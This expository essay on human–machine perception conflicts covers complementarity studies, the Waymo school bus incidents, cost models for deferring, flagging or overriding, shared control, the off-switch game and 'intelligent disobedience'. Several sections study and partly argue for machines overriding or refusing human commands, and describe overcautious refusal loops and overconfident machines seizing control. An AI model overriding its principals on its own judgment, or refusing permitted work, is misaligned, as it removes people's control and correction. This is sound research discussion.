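Combining the machine's view with the human's is worthwhile only if the result is better than following the more reliable observer alone. In *Optimally Interacting Minds*, Bahrami and colleagues (2010) found that two people judging faint visual differences together did better than the better of them alone, provided that they were about equally good at the task and could talk freely. When one was much better than the other, the pair did worse than its better member.

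*Does interaction matter?* tested the simpler rule of accepting the more confident person's answer. This worked as well as discussion when the two people were about equally reliable, but less well when they were not. In discussion, people considered how credible their partner's confidence was. A machine that follows whoever is more confident would therefore do worst when one party has a poor view and does not realise it.

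Working together can make observers less accurate. In *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface*, people searched images for a target. Those working in pairs got 33.7% of their first answers wrong, compared with 18.5% and 22.6% in two groups who worked alone. Working in a pair may have distracted them or made them try less hard. Bad advice cannot explain the gap, because they gave these first answers before exchanging any information.

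Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) studied human–AI pairs in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They collected judgements of 4,800 images from people and several image-recognition networks, adding varying amounts of visual noise to make the task harder for both. The members of a pair never communicated. Instead, a statistical model combined their answers and confidence, and estimated how strongly the two members' confidence was correlated.

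This link, a correlation written ρ, was about 0.4 for a person and a network. It was about 0.7 for two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks. For two equally good observers, the formula in the paper implies that combining them strengthens the evidence by a factor of

√(2 / (1 + ρ))

A correlation of 0.7 gives a factor of 1.08, so a second observer adds 8%. A correlation of 0.4 gives 1.20, and with a correlation of 1, the second observer adds nothing. This explains why a person and a network could outperform two people or two networks of similar ability. The advantage was clearest in the noisiest images, which suggests that combining the two can still help in conditions that impair both. But added visual noise only roughly approximates fog or glare.

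The advantage could disappear when one member was too weak. A person paired with AlexNet, an early network with low accuracy on this task, did not always beat a pair of people. The study used networks that were standard at the time, so the exact correlations may not hold for current models.

Results in practice are less encouraging. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a review of 106 studies in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination did better in only about 30% of cases.

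Guo and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Above a certain correlation between the two parties' errors, no rule that uses only their answers and confidence can be more accurate than the better party alone. When errors are that closely correlated, the parties mostly disagree when neither has strong evidence, so no weighting can reliably identify which one is right. Their formula for the threshold is exact only when both parties do little better than chance, which limits its use for a good detector. The result also does not cover discussion in which the parties find an answer that neither had at first.

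They also find that it helps if one party is good at telling when it is wrong. A machine that is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong can be a better partner than a slightly more accurate one that is equally confident in every case.

Byun and Wilder (2026) show in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that if the AI tends to be right when the human is wrong, and vice versa, a decision-maker can find strategies that guarantee an improvement even without knowing exactly how good each source is. This is a reason to give cars sensors that fail in different conditions from human eyes. A lidar adds more to a driver's view than another camera would, even if the camera is slightly more accurate.

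Designers still have to learn which errors coincide. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025) adapted the model by Steyvers and colleagues to language models, and also estimates the correlation from past answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) sorts test items by whether the human, the AI, both or neither was right. The human was right and the AI wrong in relatively few cases, so a machine that always kept its own answer would score well on average but discard the human's most valuable corrections. In one set of items, though, the human and the AI disagreed 60% of the time and their errors hardly overlapped.

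### Gathering more evidence

A machine can gather more evidence before settling a disagreement by moving to get a better view, checking another sensor or asking the person. Suppose the machine in the earlier example, left with a 4.8% probability of a hazard, has a second sensor that detects 90% of hazards with a 1% false alarm rate. Checking it would make the decision much easier, because the probability would rise to 82% if the second sensor also detected a hazard and fall to 0.5% if it didn't.

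When an embodied AI rechecks what it perceived, it needs evidence that could contradict its first reading. Ten more frames from the same camera at the same angle will probably repeat the same mistake. Moving helps if something is blocking the view, but if the AI has learned the wrong category, it needs another sensor or a person.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, studied when a robot should look and when it should ask. Their robot arm had a camera on its hand and had to pick out the object a user had requested. At each step, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, chose to move the camera, ask a question or commit to an object. The model was meant to move the camera when the missing information was in the scene, such as a label facing away, and to ask when only the user knew the answer, such as which medicine they wanted.

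The researchers compared this system with three others in nine scenes, running each once per scene. The new system was right in all nine. One of the others picked an object from its first view and was right in two scenes. The remaining two asked questions but never moved the camera, and each was right in seven.

Its advantage came entirely from the two scenes in which the requested medicine was outside the robot's first view. In one, the robot told the user that it could not see the medicine and offered two others. The user repeated the request, and the robot kept searching until it found the right box. In the other seven scenes, asking a question or two worked as well as looking. Finding the first volume of a two-book set took 16 new views, while the robots that asked needed one question. Thirty-six trials are also too few to show how often such a system would fail.

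Liu and Yang's paper is only partly about perceptual mismatches, and they state that it does not address conflicts between what the robot sees and what the user tells it. In the scene with the missing medicine, the robot reported only that the box was not in its current view, so the user's insistence did not contradict it. If the robot instead read the label as a stomach remedy, and the user replied that they had moved their allergy tablets into that box the day before, rereading the label would not help. The user knows the box's history, and the robot might have to open it or accept the user's word. Liu and Yang suggest that a robot in such a conflict would need to judge how reliable each source is, then look again, ask again, check another way or postpone its choice.

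### The Austin school bus

An incident in Austin, Texas, shows how asking a person can go wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The agency's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined the cause.

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers who approach such a bus to stop and remain stopped. The street has two lanes in each direction, a left-turn lane and no central divider. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

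An empty driverless Jaguar operated by Waymo was heading east toward the bus and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right. The worker answered "No". The Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus crashed.

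The worker's answer was wrong, but the NTSB has not explained why. It also has not reported the car's own estimate of whether the signals were active, so outsiders can't tell how badly the car weighed the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car estimated a 90% chance that the signals were active, and that remote workers answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", there would still be a 16% chance that the bus was loading children, which is far too high for the car to proceed. If the car's own estimate had been 50%, the remaining chance would have been 2%.

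Stopping does not show that the estimate was high, since a cautious car would also stop when unsure. The request for help also reveals little, because Waymo says its cars sometimes ask for more context even when they could confidently proceed, in a letter released by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026).

The worker also could not see the scene directly, as a driver or passenger could. In another letter released by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the robotaxi company Zoox says its remote workers see what the car's system sees. If the same is true at Waymo, a camera with a poor view of the stop arms would give both the car and the worker a poor view. Waymo explains in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote workers respond to requests and do not monitor cars continuously, so the worker may also have missed what happened before the question.

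Waymo's letter describes one safeguard: the car can reject bad advice, such as a suggested path that a cyclist is about to enter. The car can check that path because its own sensors can detect the cyclist. A factual answer to the car's question is harder to check, particularly if the car asked because its own evidence was unclear. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, finds that the Austin incident casts doubt on companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The incident shows that this safeguard failed once, but how often it fails is unknown because all seven companies that the senator questioned refused to disclose how often remote workers help their cars.

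### A better question and a second check

The car's question combined two facts, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean that the vehicle was another kind of bus, that it was a school bus with its lights off, or that the worker was looking at the wrong vehicle. Separate questions would have shown which part the worker disputed: "Is this a school bus?", "Are its red lights flashing?" and "Is a stop arm out?" The worker also needs an "I can't tell" option, since a worker who can't see clearly may otherwise answer "No".

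The car could also mark the bus on the image and play a few seconds of video, since a single frame could catch a strobing light between flashes. It is less clear whether the car should state its own view first. Telling the worker that it detects an extended stop arm would direct attention to the right place, but might lead a hurried worker to agree without looking. As a compromise, the car could ask for the worker's answer first and reveal its own view only if the two conflict.

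How quickly a remote worker answers may matter too. Waymo says in its letter that it measures its remote workers on both correctness and handling time, and that answers typically take seconds. Nothing in the NTSB's account shows that the Austin worker hurried, but a car that has already stopped has time for a slower, more careful answer.

The car would make a second check after the "No". If its cameras still showed a stop arm, it could stay where it was and report the conflict. A second worker looking at the same images might repeat the first one's mistake, so evidence from another source would be more useful. Koopman points out that online apps already track school buses. Their data could confirm that the vehicle was a school bus on its route, though not whether its lights were flashing.

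Other drivers' behaviour would have been a poor check. Four cars illegally passed the bus before the worker answered, which might suggest that the signals were off.

A car that never accepts a "No" could wait indefinitely opposite a parked bus with a faulty light, blocking traffic. The car needs some way to move on, for example after two workers with different camera views agree and its own sensors show no children near the road.

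### The recall and the recall query

A software change, rather than a wrong answer from a remote worker, led to some of Waymo's other school bus violations. Waymo described the problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. An August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software in some cars that had stopped for a school bus then classified them as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and they drove on while the bus's signals were still active.

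The fault was in the car's prediction and priorities, so a better way to combine reports from the car and a remote worker would not have fixed it. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and reported no collisions. The company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December.

The Austin incident therefore happened about two months after the update. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the recall remedy had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo declared the update complete. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. NHTSA will look for the causes of the later incidents, which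 could be the old fault, a new one, wrong answers from remote workers or some mixture.

Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is encouraging, but part of the period fell in the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Citations also depend on someone recording the violation. Koopman notes that Austin's buses have cameras that catch passing cars, while the reports from Atlanta depended on witnesses.

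## Choosing whether to defer, flag, explain or override

A machine that puts the probability of a hazard at 4.8% will be right about 95% of the time if it treats the way as clear. Its decision should also depend on how much harm a mistake would cause, the drawbacks of the alternatives, how much time is left and whether anyone could undo a mistaken action.

### Comparing the costs

Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, estimated as in the previous section. In an invented example, a hazard that nobody prevents costs 100, a needless override costs 5, and a flag costs 1 for the interruption. When the hazard is real, a human who gets a flag corrects course 80% of the time. The expected costs are then

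defer = 100*p*

override = 5(1 − *p*)

flag = 1 + 0.2 × 100*p*

Deferring causes a loss only if the hazard is real, and overriding causes one only if there is no hazard. Flagging always causes a loss of 1, plus the damage from the 20% of real hazards that the human fails to avoid despite the warning. To keep the example simple, we assume that an override always works and that a human who isn't warned never notices the hazard.

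| Response | *p* = 4.8% | *p* = 29% | *p* = 4.8%, no time for the human to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer | 4.8 | 29 | 4.8 |
| Override | 4.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Flag | 2.0 | 6.8 | 5.8 |

At 4.8%, flagging is clearly best. At 29%, the machine should override, because relying on a human who misses one real hazard in five is too risky. With the losses used here, deferring is best below 1.25%, flagging between 1.25% and 16%, and overriding above 16%. The range for flagging is wide, so the machine can often choose well from a rough estimate.

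If the human has no time to react, a flag prevents nothing and still adds a loss of 1, so it is the worst choice when *p* is 4.8%. Deferring and overriding have the same expected loss when *p* is 5/105, or just under 4.8%, so a small error in the estimate of *p* could change which of them the machine chooses.

### Time and the chance to undo a mistake

In most real cases, people have some time to respond, but not plenty. At 4.8%, flagging still has the lowest expected loss as long as at least 22% of people would correct course in the time available. A designer could therefore measure how quickly people respond to a particular alert, and have the machine stop relying on that alert when too little time is left.

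If the machine has time, it can also check its own perception. A reading from the second sensor in the previous section would either raise the probability of a hazard to 82% or lower it to 0.5%. If the machine overrides in the first case and defers in the second, the average loss is about 0.5, compared with 2.0 for flagging straight away. The check is worth making if the delay adds a loss of less than about 1.4.

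The harm from a needless override depends heavily on whether the machine can reverse it. A robotic arm that pauses above a counter can carry on a moment later. A car that swerves into the next lane may hit someone there, so suppose we rate the harm of a needless swerve at 50 instead of 5. If there is a 29% chance that the override is needed, the expected harm of overriding would then be about 36, more than that of deferring.

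Explaining is most useful in such cases. Suppose an explanation adds a loss of 3, because it takes longer than a flag, and raises the share of real hazards that the human avoids to 95%. If the chance that the hazard is real is 29%, the expected loss is about 4.5. That is more than for a low-loss override, but less than the 6.8 for a flag and much less than for the swerve. An explanation also lets the human correct the machine's view, which may prevent the same disagreement next time. The formula leaves out this benefit because it covers only the current decision.

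The machine can sometimes defer on a reversible step and settle the disagreement before an irreversible one. The arm in the kitchen can safely grip a hot mug, for example, so it can pick the mug up when the woman tells it to, then check the temperature before handing it over.

Changing who is in control has its own cost, since the person taking over needs time and attention to understand the situation. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, include this cost in a rule for a human who supervises an autonomous system. The human should take over without waiting for the system to ask when

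expected saving > cost of switching / probability that the human follows through

If switching carries a penalty of 1 and the human follows through half the time, the resulting reduction in penalty has to exceed 2. In simulations of a drone holding its altitude, this approach led to a lower penalty than leaving either party in permanent control, but the probability of following through did not come from real operators. The model also covers only part of the problem, because the machine can never take control without the human's agreement, and both parties know the drone's true state, so they never disagree about what is there.

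### Why averaging two commands fails

Many shared-control systems avoid choosing between the two parties by blending their commands. If *u*_h is the human's command and *u*_r is the robot's, the combined command is

*u* = (1 − *w*)*u*_h + *w u*_r

where *w* is the robot's weight, between 0 and 1. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) notes that switching control is a special case of blending, in which one party has all the weight.

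Suppose an obstacle extends half a metre to either side of a vehicle's path. The human steers one metre to the left of the obstacle's centre, and the machine steers one metre to the right. Both paths are safe, but averaging them with equal weights sends the vehicle into the middle of the obstacle. Any weight between 25% and 75% for the machine causes a collision.

Trautman (2015) points out in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* that the average of two safe paths can be unsafe. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) found collisions of this kind in a simulated robot arm, even when the simulated human was nearly perfect. They happened because the human and the robot sometimes aimed for opposite sides of an obstacle.

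Blending also fails when only one party detects an obstacle. If the human drives straight and the machine steers one metre to the right, giving the machine's command a 40% weight moves the vehicle 40 centimetres to the right. That is too little to avoid a real obstacle, and unnecessary if there is none. Blending works only when every command between the two is acceptable, such as when one party wants to drive at 30 km/h and the other at 40 km/h on an empty road.

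Trautman argues that the problem arises because the machine chooses a single best path before averaging it with the human's command. He proposes that the machine instead consider several possible paths and choose the one that best combines safety, efficiency and agreement with the human. In the example, it would drop its plan to pass on the right and help the human pass on the left.

A second remedy is to keep the blended command but adjust it when it would bring the robot too close to an obstacle. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter that keeps a robot arm at least a set distance from obstacles. The closer the arm gets to that limit, the more slowly the filter lets it approach. In simulations and a virtual-reality study with ten people, the filter kept the arm farther from obstacles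 and reduced the time it spent too close, without reducing task performance.

This solves the geometric problem but not the perceptual one. The filter relies on the machine's record of where the obstacles are, so it can't protect against an obstacle the machine has missed. If the machine has detected an obstacle that doesn't exist, the filter can keep the human away from a safe place. When the human and the machine perceive the scene differently, the filter acts as an override, however much weight the blend gave the human's input.

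Setting the weight is also harder than it looks. Many systems give the machine more weight as it becomes more confident about the human's goal, although it may be confident about the goal and still bad at reaching it. Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026), in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, set the weight with

*w* = σ[κ(αβ − τ) − δ]

Here α is the machine's confidence about the goal, β is its confidence in its own ability, and δ measures how far the two commands diverge, from 0 for the same direction to 1 for opposite directions. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The constants τ and κ set where control starts to shift and how sharply it shifts.

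Twelve people used a small robot arm to move and stack blocks, with 48 trials for each method.

| Method | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 10% |
| Weight based on confidence about the goal | 44% |
| Human alone | 83% |
| Weight based on both kinds of confidence | 92% |

Two of the three kinds of help were much worse than no help. The third was better than no help, but this result is less certain because the difference was about four trials and everyone did the unassisted trials first, when they had the least practice.

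The formula can also give the machine more control than the human when their commands directly conflict. With the paper's constants (τ = 0.4 and κ = 5) and both kinds of confidence at 90%, the machine's weight is 89% when the commands agree and 74% when they point in opposite directions. The measure of ability is a weak safeguard because it is based on how smooth the machine's planned movements are and how closely repeated plans agree. A machine that consistently misreads the scene could produce smooth, consistent plans and score well.

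### The case for deferring to the human

If averaging is unsafe, a simple alternative is to always follow the human. The main reasons for doing so are that the human knows the goal, bears responsibility for the outcome and can correct the machine. A hazard the human cannot see weakens each of these reasons in a different way.

The first premise usually holds. The woman in the kitchen knows better than the robot arm whether she wants a drink, but she may not know how hot the mug is. Her goal may even be a reason not to follow her command, because she presumably doesn't want to burn her hand.

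*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this gap between orders and goals with a robot that uses a person's orders to estimate what the person values. It proves that the best possible robot will sometimes disobey a person who does not always order the best action. The people in the model make random errors rather than overlook hazards, but an order from someone who cannot see a hazard can be just as far from what they would want if they saw it.

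In the same paper's simulations, a robot whose model omitted some of the things a person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed, which is a strong reason for caution. For example, a robot arm whose model leaves out that people warm their hands on hot mugs might keep refusing a sensible request for one. Adding irrelevant factors to the model did much less harm and made the robot more obedient.

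Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks how often it would have acted differently based on its own model. Frequent disagreement on first orders suggests the model is missing something, so the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but err towards obedience while their models are unreliable.

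The second premise, responsibility, is a reason to let people make decisions they will have to answer for. But it is hard to hold a driver responsible for hitting a cyclist if only the car detected the cyclist and it didn't warn the driver. Responsibility therefore supports flagging or explaining more than silent deference. Being responsible also doesn't give the driver the right to accept a risk on the cyclist's behalf. The section on driving covers the legal limits on overriding drivers.

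The third premise depends mostly on whether the person can check the machine's reading. The woman can look for steam or bring her hand near the mug, while a driver can't check a radar reading of a pedestrian hidden by fog. The driver can still stop the car from braking, but would do so without any evidence about the pedestrian.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper on AI safety, makes the argument for deference more precise. It models a robot that could take an action on a person's behalf but is unsure whether the person would benefit. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action's value to the person, *U*, may be negative, and the robot and the person both aim to maximize value for the person.

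| Robot's choice | Person switches it off | Person lets it act |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Wait | 0 | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

When the robot acts at once, it gives the person no chance to stop it, so the value is *U* in both columns.

Suppose the robot's action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case applies and chooses correctly, waiting for their decision is worth 7 on average, because the action goes ahead only when it is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the person always chooses correctly, and is better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

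The result changes if the person makes mistakes. In this example, waiting is better than acting only if the person chooses wrongly less than 30% of the time, which is how often the robot would be wrong if it acted at once. The paper's own example is that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a large off switch.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reports a similar result for robots that learn a person's preferences from examples. In 1,000 simulations with an imperfect human, robots that kept only a single best estimate of the preferences never deferred, while robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. The paper also considers cases where communicating reduces the payoff. In the example above, waiting for a perfect human is worth 3 more than acting at once, so it stops being worthwhile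 if asking reduces the payoff by more than 3.

#### When each party has private information

In the original off-switch game, the person has all the relevant information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that a person may know a crucial fact the robot lacks, but do not analyse the reverse case. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) allows each party to observe something the other cannot.

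In their main example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
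| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person should refuse on the old system, because the average result there is negative. The person should agree on the new system, and the average value across both is 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code immediately and asks permission only for new code. The person can then infer that a request means new code, and agrees only on the new system. This raises the average to 1.75, although the assistant sometimes runs old code on the wrong system.

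A machine with private information does not always do best by deferring, even to a perfectly rational person who wants the same outcome. Garber and colleagues prove that if one party knows everything relevant that the other knows, that party can safely make the decision alone. When a machine and a person perceive a scene differently, often each knows something relevant that the other doesn't. For example, the arm may have a temperature reading, while the woman knows that she has just added cold water.

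If the assistant can communicate, it may not have to choose between deferring and using its private information. If it could tell the person which code it had, it could always leave the decision to the person, and the pair would run only the two good combinations, for an average value of 2. This is a strong argument for flagging or explaining when there is time.

However, giving people more information can make a machine defer less, even as the average result improves. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the person knows only the first digit of the version number. If the person knows the full number, the best assistant acts alone on one type of code and waits on the other, because the person can now infer from its waiting which type of code it has.

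The proofs assume that asking has no drawbacks, the person is rational and the parties make only one decision. They also assume that both parties know how the game works, including how their observations relate to the true situation. A machine that overestimates the accuracy of its sensors violates that last assumption, so the result does not justify its acting alone.

### Intelligent disobedience

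Guide dogs offer a practical model for acting on private information. A dog that detects an approaching car will refuse its handler's command to cross the road. This is intelligent disobedience, the refusal of a command to prevent harm that the person has not perceived. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI systems should have a similar ability, and describes five steps for using it. Applied to the hot mug, they are:

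1. The arm keeps a standing objective, such as not injuring its user.
2. It identifies the user's immediate objective, which is to get a drink.
3. It infers her plan, which is to take the mug in her hand.
4. It checks the plan against both objectives and finds that the mug could burn her.
5. It looks for a way to resolve the conflict, such as asking a question, offering the glass instead or, if necessary, refusing.

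The third step distinguishes intelligent disobedience from a simple safety limit. A temperature limit would stop the arm from touching any hot mug, even one the woman wanted to empty into the sink.

Mirsky also distinguishes refusing a command from taking control. A dog refuses when it stands still at the kerb, and briefly takes control when it pulls its handler around an obstacle. Taking control is harder for a machine, because it has to find a safe alternative as well as recognise the danger. Mirsky finds temporary takeovers mainly in navigation, where goals and rules are fairly clear. She notes that in surgery and mental health care, goals are harder to infer and mistakes may take longer to show up, which encourages designers to favour compliance.

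Mirsky proposes that in early systems the machine and the human should share the same objectives, designers should define in advance when the machine may act alone, and human designers should keep ultimate control. That control protects against a machine that sets its own rules, but it does not give the user the final say. Mirsky also asks who is accountable when a refusal causes harm, but she does not settle the question.

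#### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the guide dog's situation as a two-player game. The leader, like the handler, proposes an action, and the follower, like the dog, obeys or disobeys. If the follower obeys, the action takes place; otherwise, nothing changes.

An action can reach the goal, harm the leader, or do neither. The follower can tell all three apart, but the leader can only recognise actions that reach the goal. The leader gets 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for being harmed. In the version for training AI systems, the follower's payoffs are as follows.

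| | Harmful action | Harmless action |
|---|---|---|
| Follower obeys | −1 | 0 |
| Follower disobeys | +1 | −1 |

The follower's best strategy in a single round is to refuse harmful actions and carry out the rest. The leader should propose an action that reaches the goal if there is one. Otherwise, the leader can propose an action that might lead towards the goal and rely on the follower to refuse it if it is harmful.

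Longer games can contain a "safety trap", a set of situations where no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another situation in the set. The leader keeps proposing actions, the follower keeps blocking the harmful ones, and the leader never reaches the goal. The follower gains a point each time it prevents harm, so it benefits from staying in the trap. Hornig and Mirsky argue that the players can avoid the trap if a route to the goal exists, because the leader can keep proposing actions that reach the goal and the follower loses a point each time it refuses one.

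This depends on the leader recognising such an action when it becomes available. In the kitchen, the woman might keep asking for the mug and the arm might keep refusing, with neither considering the glass beside the mug. Hornig and Mirsky consider it an advantage that the follower needs no reward for reaching the goal, since this makes the follower simpler to design. But without that reward, the follower also has no reason to suggest the glass.

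Giving robots more responses to choose from could help. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) describes a simulation in which a robot can obey, refuse in several ways, ask for clarification or propose a safer alternative. Safety-focused training methods made the simulated robots more robust but also more likely to be overly cautious. A rule that blocked compliance with high-risk commands eliminated unsafe compliance. People who rated written scenarios trusted a robot most when its refusal came with a workable alternative. The simulation extends ratings of these short scenarios to repeated interactions, so it only approximates how trust changes over time.

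#### When the follower can be wrong

In the game, the follower identifies harmful actions without error. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that real AI systems make mistakes and might obey a harmful command. Refusing a harmless command may be a much more common mistake when hazards are rare. With the invented detector from the previous section, a machine that disobeyed an attentive human whenever it detected a hazard would refuse about 20 harmless commands for each harmful one.

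With the payoffs in the table, a fallible follower should disobey only when the probability of harm exceeds one third, so at 29% it would obey. In the cost example, a machine that can only defer or override should override when the probability exceeds 4.8%. The thresholds differ because a needless refusal in the game is as bad as obeying a harmful command, while an unprevented hazard in the cost example is 20 times worse than a needless override. Training a real machine with the game's payoffs could therefore make it too obedient when the harm is severe.

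### Letting either party stop the action

Another way to handle errors is to let either party stop the action and require both to agree before it continues. This rule is attractive because nobody has to work out who is right. With the error rates from the previous section, the machine alone would miss 5% of hazards, but both parties would miss only 0.5% if their errors were independent. But the rule causes more needless stops. The machine alone gives a false alarm in 2% of harmless cases, while at least one of the two does so in about 7%.

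The rule works best before an action begins. A car waiting at a junction can usually stay there while it and the driver settle a disagreement, and a robot arm can leave a mug on the counter. In Hornig and Mirsky's game, disobeying likewise leaves the world unchanged.

Stopping partway through an action has its own risks. A wheelchair that stops halfway across a road leaves its user in the path of traffic. Mirsky gives the example of a surgical robot that pauses a surgeon's stitching when it detects unexpected bleeding. The pause could prevent further injury, but the pause could also cause harm if the stitch was about to close the bleeding vessel.

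If the cost rule assigns a penalty of 50 to a needless stop on a motorway, stopping at a 4.8% probability of a hazard has an expected penalty of about 48, compared with 4.8 for carrying on. A rule that let either party stop the car on such weak evidence would be far more dangerous than deferring.

A safer version would let either party trigger a fallback action suited to the situation. The wheelchair would wait if it had not yet entered the road, and continue to the far kerb if it was nearly across. A vehicle on a motorway might slow gradually and leave the lane when there is space. Designers would have to define these actions in advance, because there is no time to negotiate them in the middle of a road.

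Falling back to a safer action can still fail if the human and the machine disagree about which action is safer. A driver may think the lane to the right is empty when the car has detected a motorcycle there. The machine then has to compare the possible harm from each available action, including carrying on. It also needs a way to end a stop, because if either party can block movement indefinitely, a faulty sensor can keep an AI-controlled wheelchair from ever leaving the kerb.

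### Overconfident machines

The main objection to letting machines override people is that the machines may do it most often when they are wrong. A machine that overestimates its accuracy also overestimates *p*, and a high *p* makes an override seem worthwhile. Results from Milli et al., Benavoli et al. and Du et al. support this concern. In all three, machines took too much control when they failed to account for gaps in their own knowledge or ability.

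Overconfidence does more harm when it leads a machine to override than when it leads it to flag. In the heavy-rain example from the previous section, the true probability of a hazard is 1%, but a machine that relies on its good-weather error rates estimates 4.8%. The loss would be 1.0 for deferring, 1.2 for flagging and about 5 for overriding. Compared with deferring, acting on the mistaken estimate therefore adds only 0.2 to the loss if the machine flags, but about 4 if it overrides.

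One reply to the objection is to limit overrides to brief, reversible actions, in line with Mirsky's suggestion that a machine might take over only for a limited time. An arm could hold still for two seconds, flag the hazard and then follow the person's next command. Suppose a needless pause has a cost of 0.5, and pausing gives a person who would otherwise have no time to react the usual 80% chance of avoiding a real hazard. At a 4.8% probability of a hazard, pausing and flagging would have an expected cost of about 2.4, half that of deferring or fully overriding. If the true probability were only 1%, the expected cost would be about 1.7, so an overconfident machine would do limited damage.

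The limit is a disadvantage when the machine is right. At 29%, pausing and flagging would lead to a loss of about 7.2, twice that of a full override, because one person in five would still go ahead into the hazard. Some hazards also can't be handled with a brief, reversible response. A car that detects a child in the road may have to brake as hard as it can, which risks a collision from behind that nobody can undo.

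Repeated pauses can also add up to a permanent refusal. If a faulty sensor keeps reporting that a mug is hot, an arm that pauses for two seconds at every command may never deliver the mug. So the limit has to cover both how long each intervention lasts and how often the machine may intervene on the same evidence. After the first pause, the arm could require a new reading from a different sensor before it pauses again.

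## Deciding what to say, how and when

A machine that flags or explains a mismatch has to choose its wording and timing. Walker (2025), in *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent*, warns that a robot that floods people with status information or distracts them with badly timed alerts is a hazard. Such a robot can be worse than one that gives no information.

### Matching the message to the time available

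English speech at a normal pace takes about 0.4 seconds a word. Suppose a hedge at a junction hides a cyclist from a driver, but a lidar on the car's roof detects the cyclist over the hedge. The car could tell the driver about the cyclist in a short, medium or long message.

| Time available | Message | Time to speak it |
|---|---|---|
| About a second | "Right!" | 0.4 seconds |
| Several seconds | "Cyclist behind the hedge, right." | 2 seconds |
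| No time pressure, after the junction | "The roof sensor detected a cyclist behind the hedge on the right, so the car slowed down. The hedge blocks the view from the driver's seat. If there was no cyclist, say so." | 13 seconds |

The single word only tells the driver where to look. The second message also tells them what to look for and why it isn't visible yet. The full explanation comes too late to help at this junction, but it lets the driver correct the car. On the driver's daily route, the car could also explain before setting off that the hedge hides cyclists.

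Arabian, Goodridge and Merat (2025), in *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, tested one-word warnings on 48 people in a driving simulator. A partly automated car travelled at 60 mph in the middle of three lanes until the screens went grey for about four seconds. When the picture returned, the automation had switched off, a stationary vehicle was three seconds ahead and a truck was in one of the side lanes. Drivers who had heard "Left" or "Right" began to steer after about half a second. After "Look", they took 0.93 seconds, so the car travelled about 11 metres farther before they steered. Their first turn of the wheel was in the correct direction about 95% of the time after a directional word and 86% of the time after "Look".

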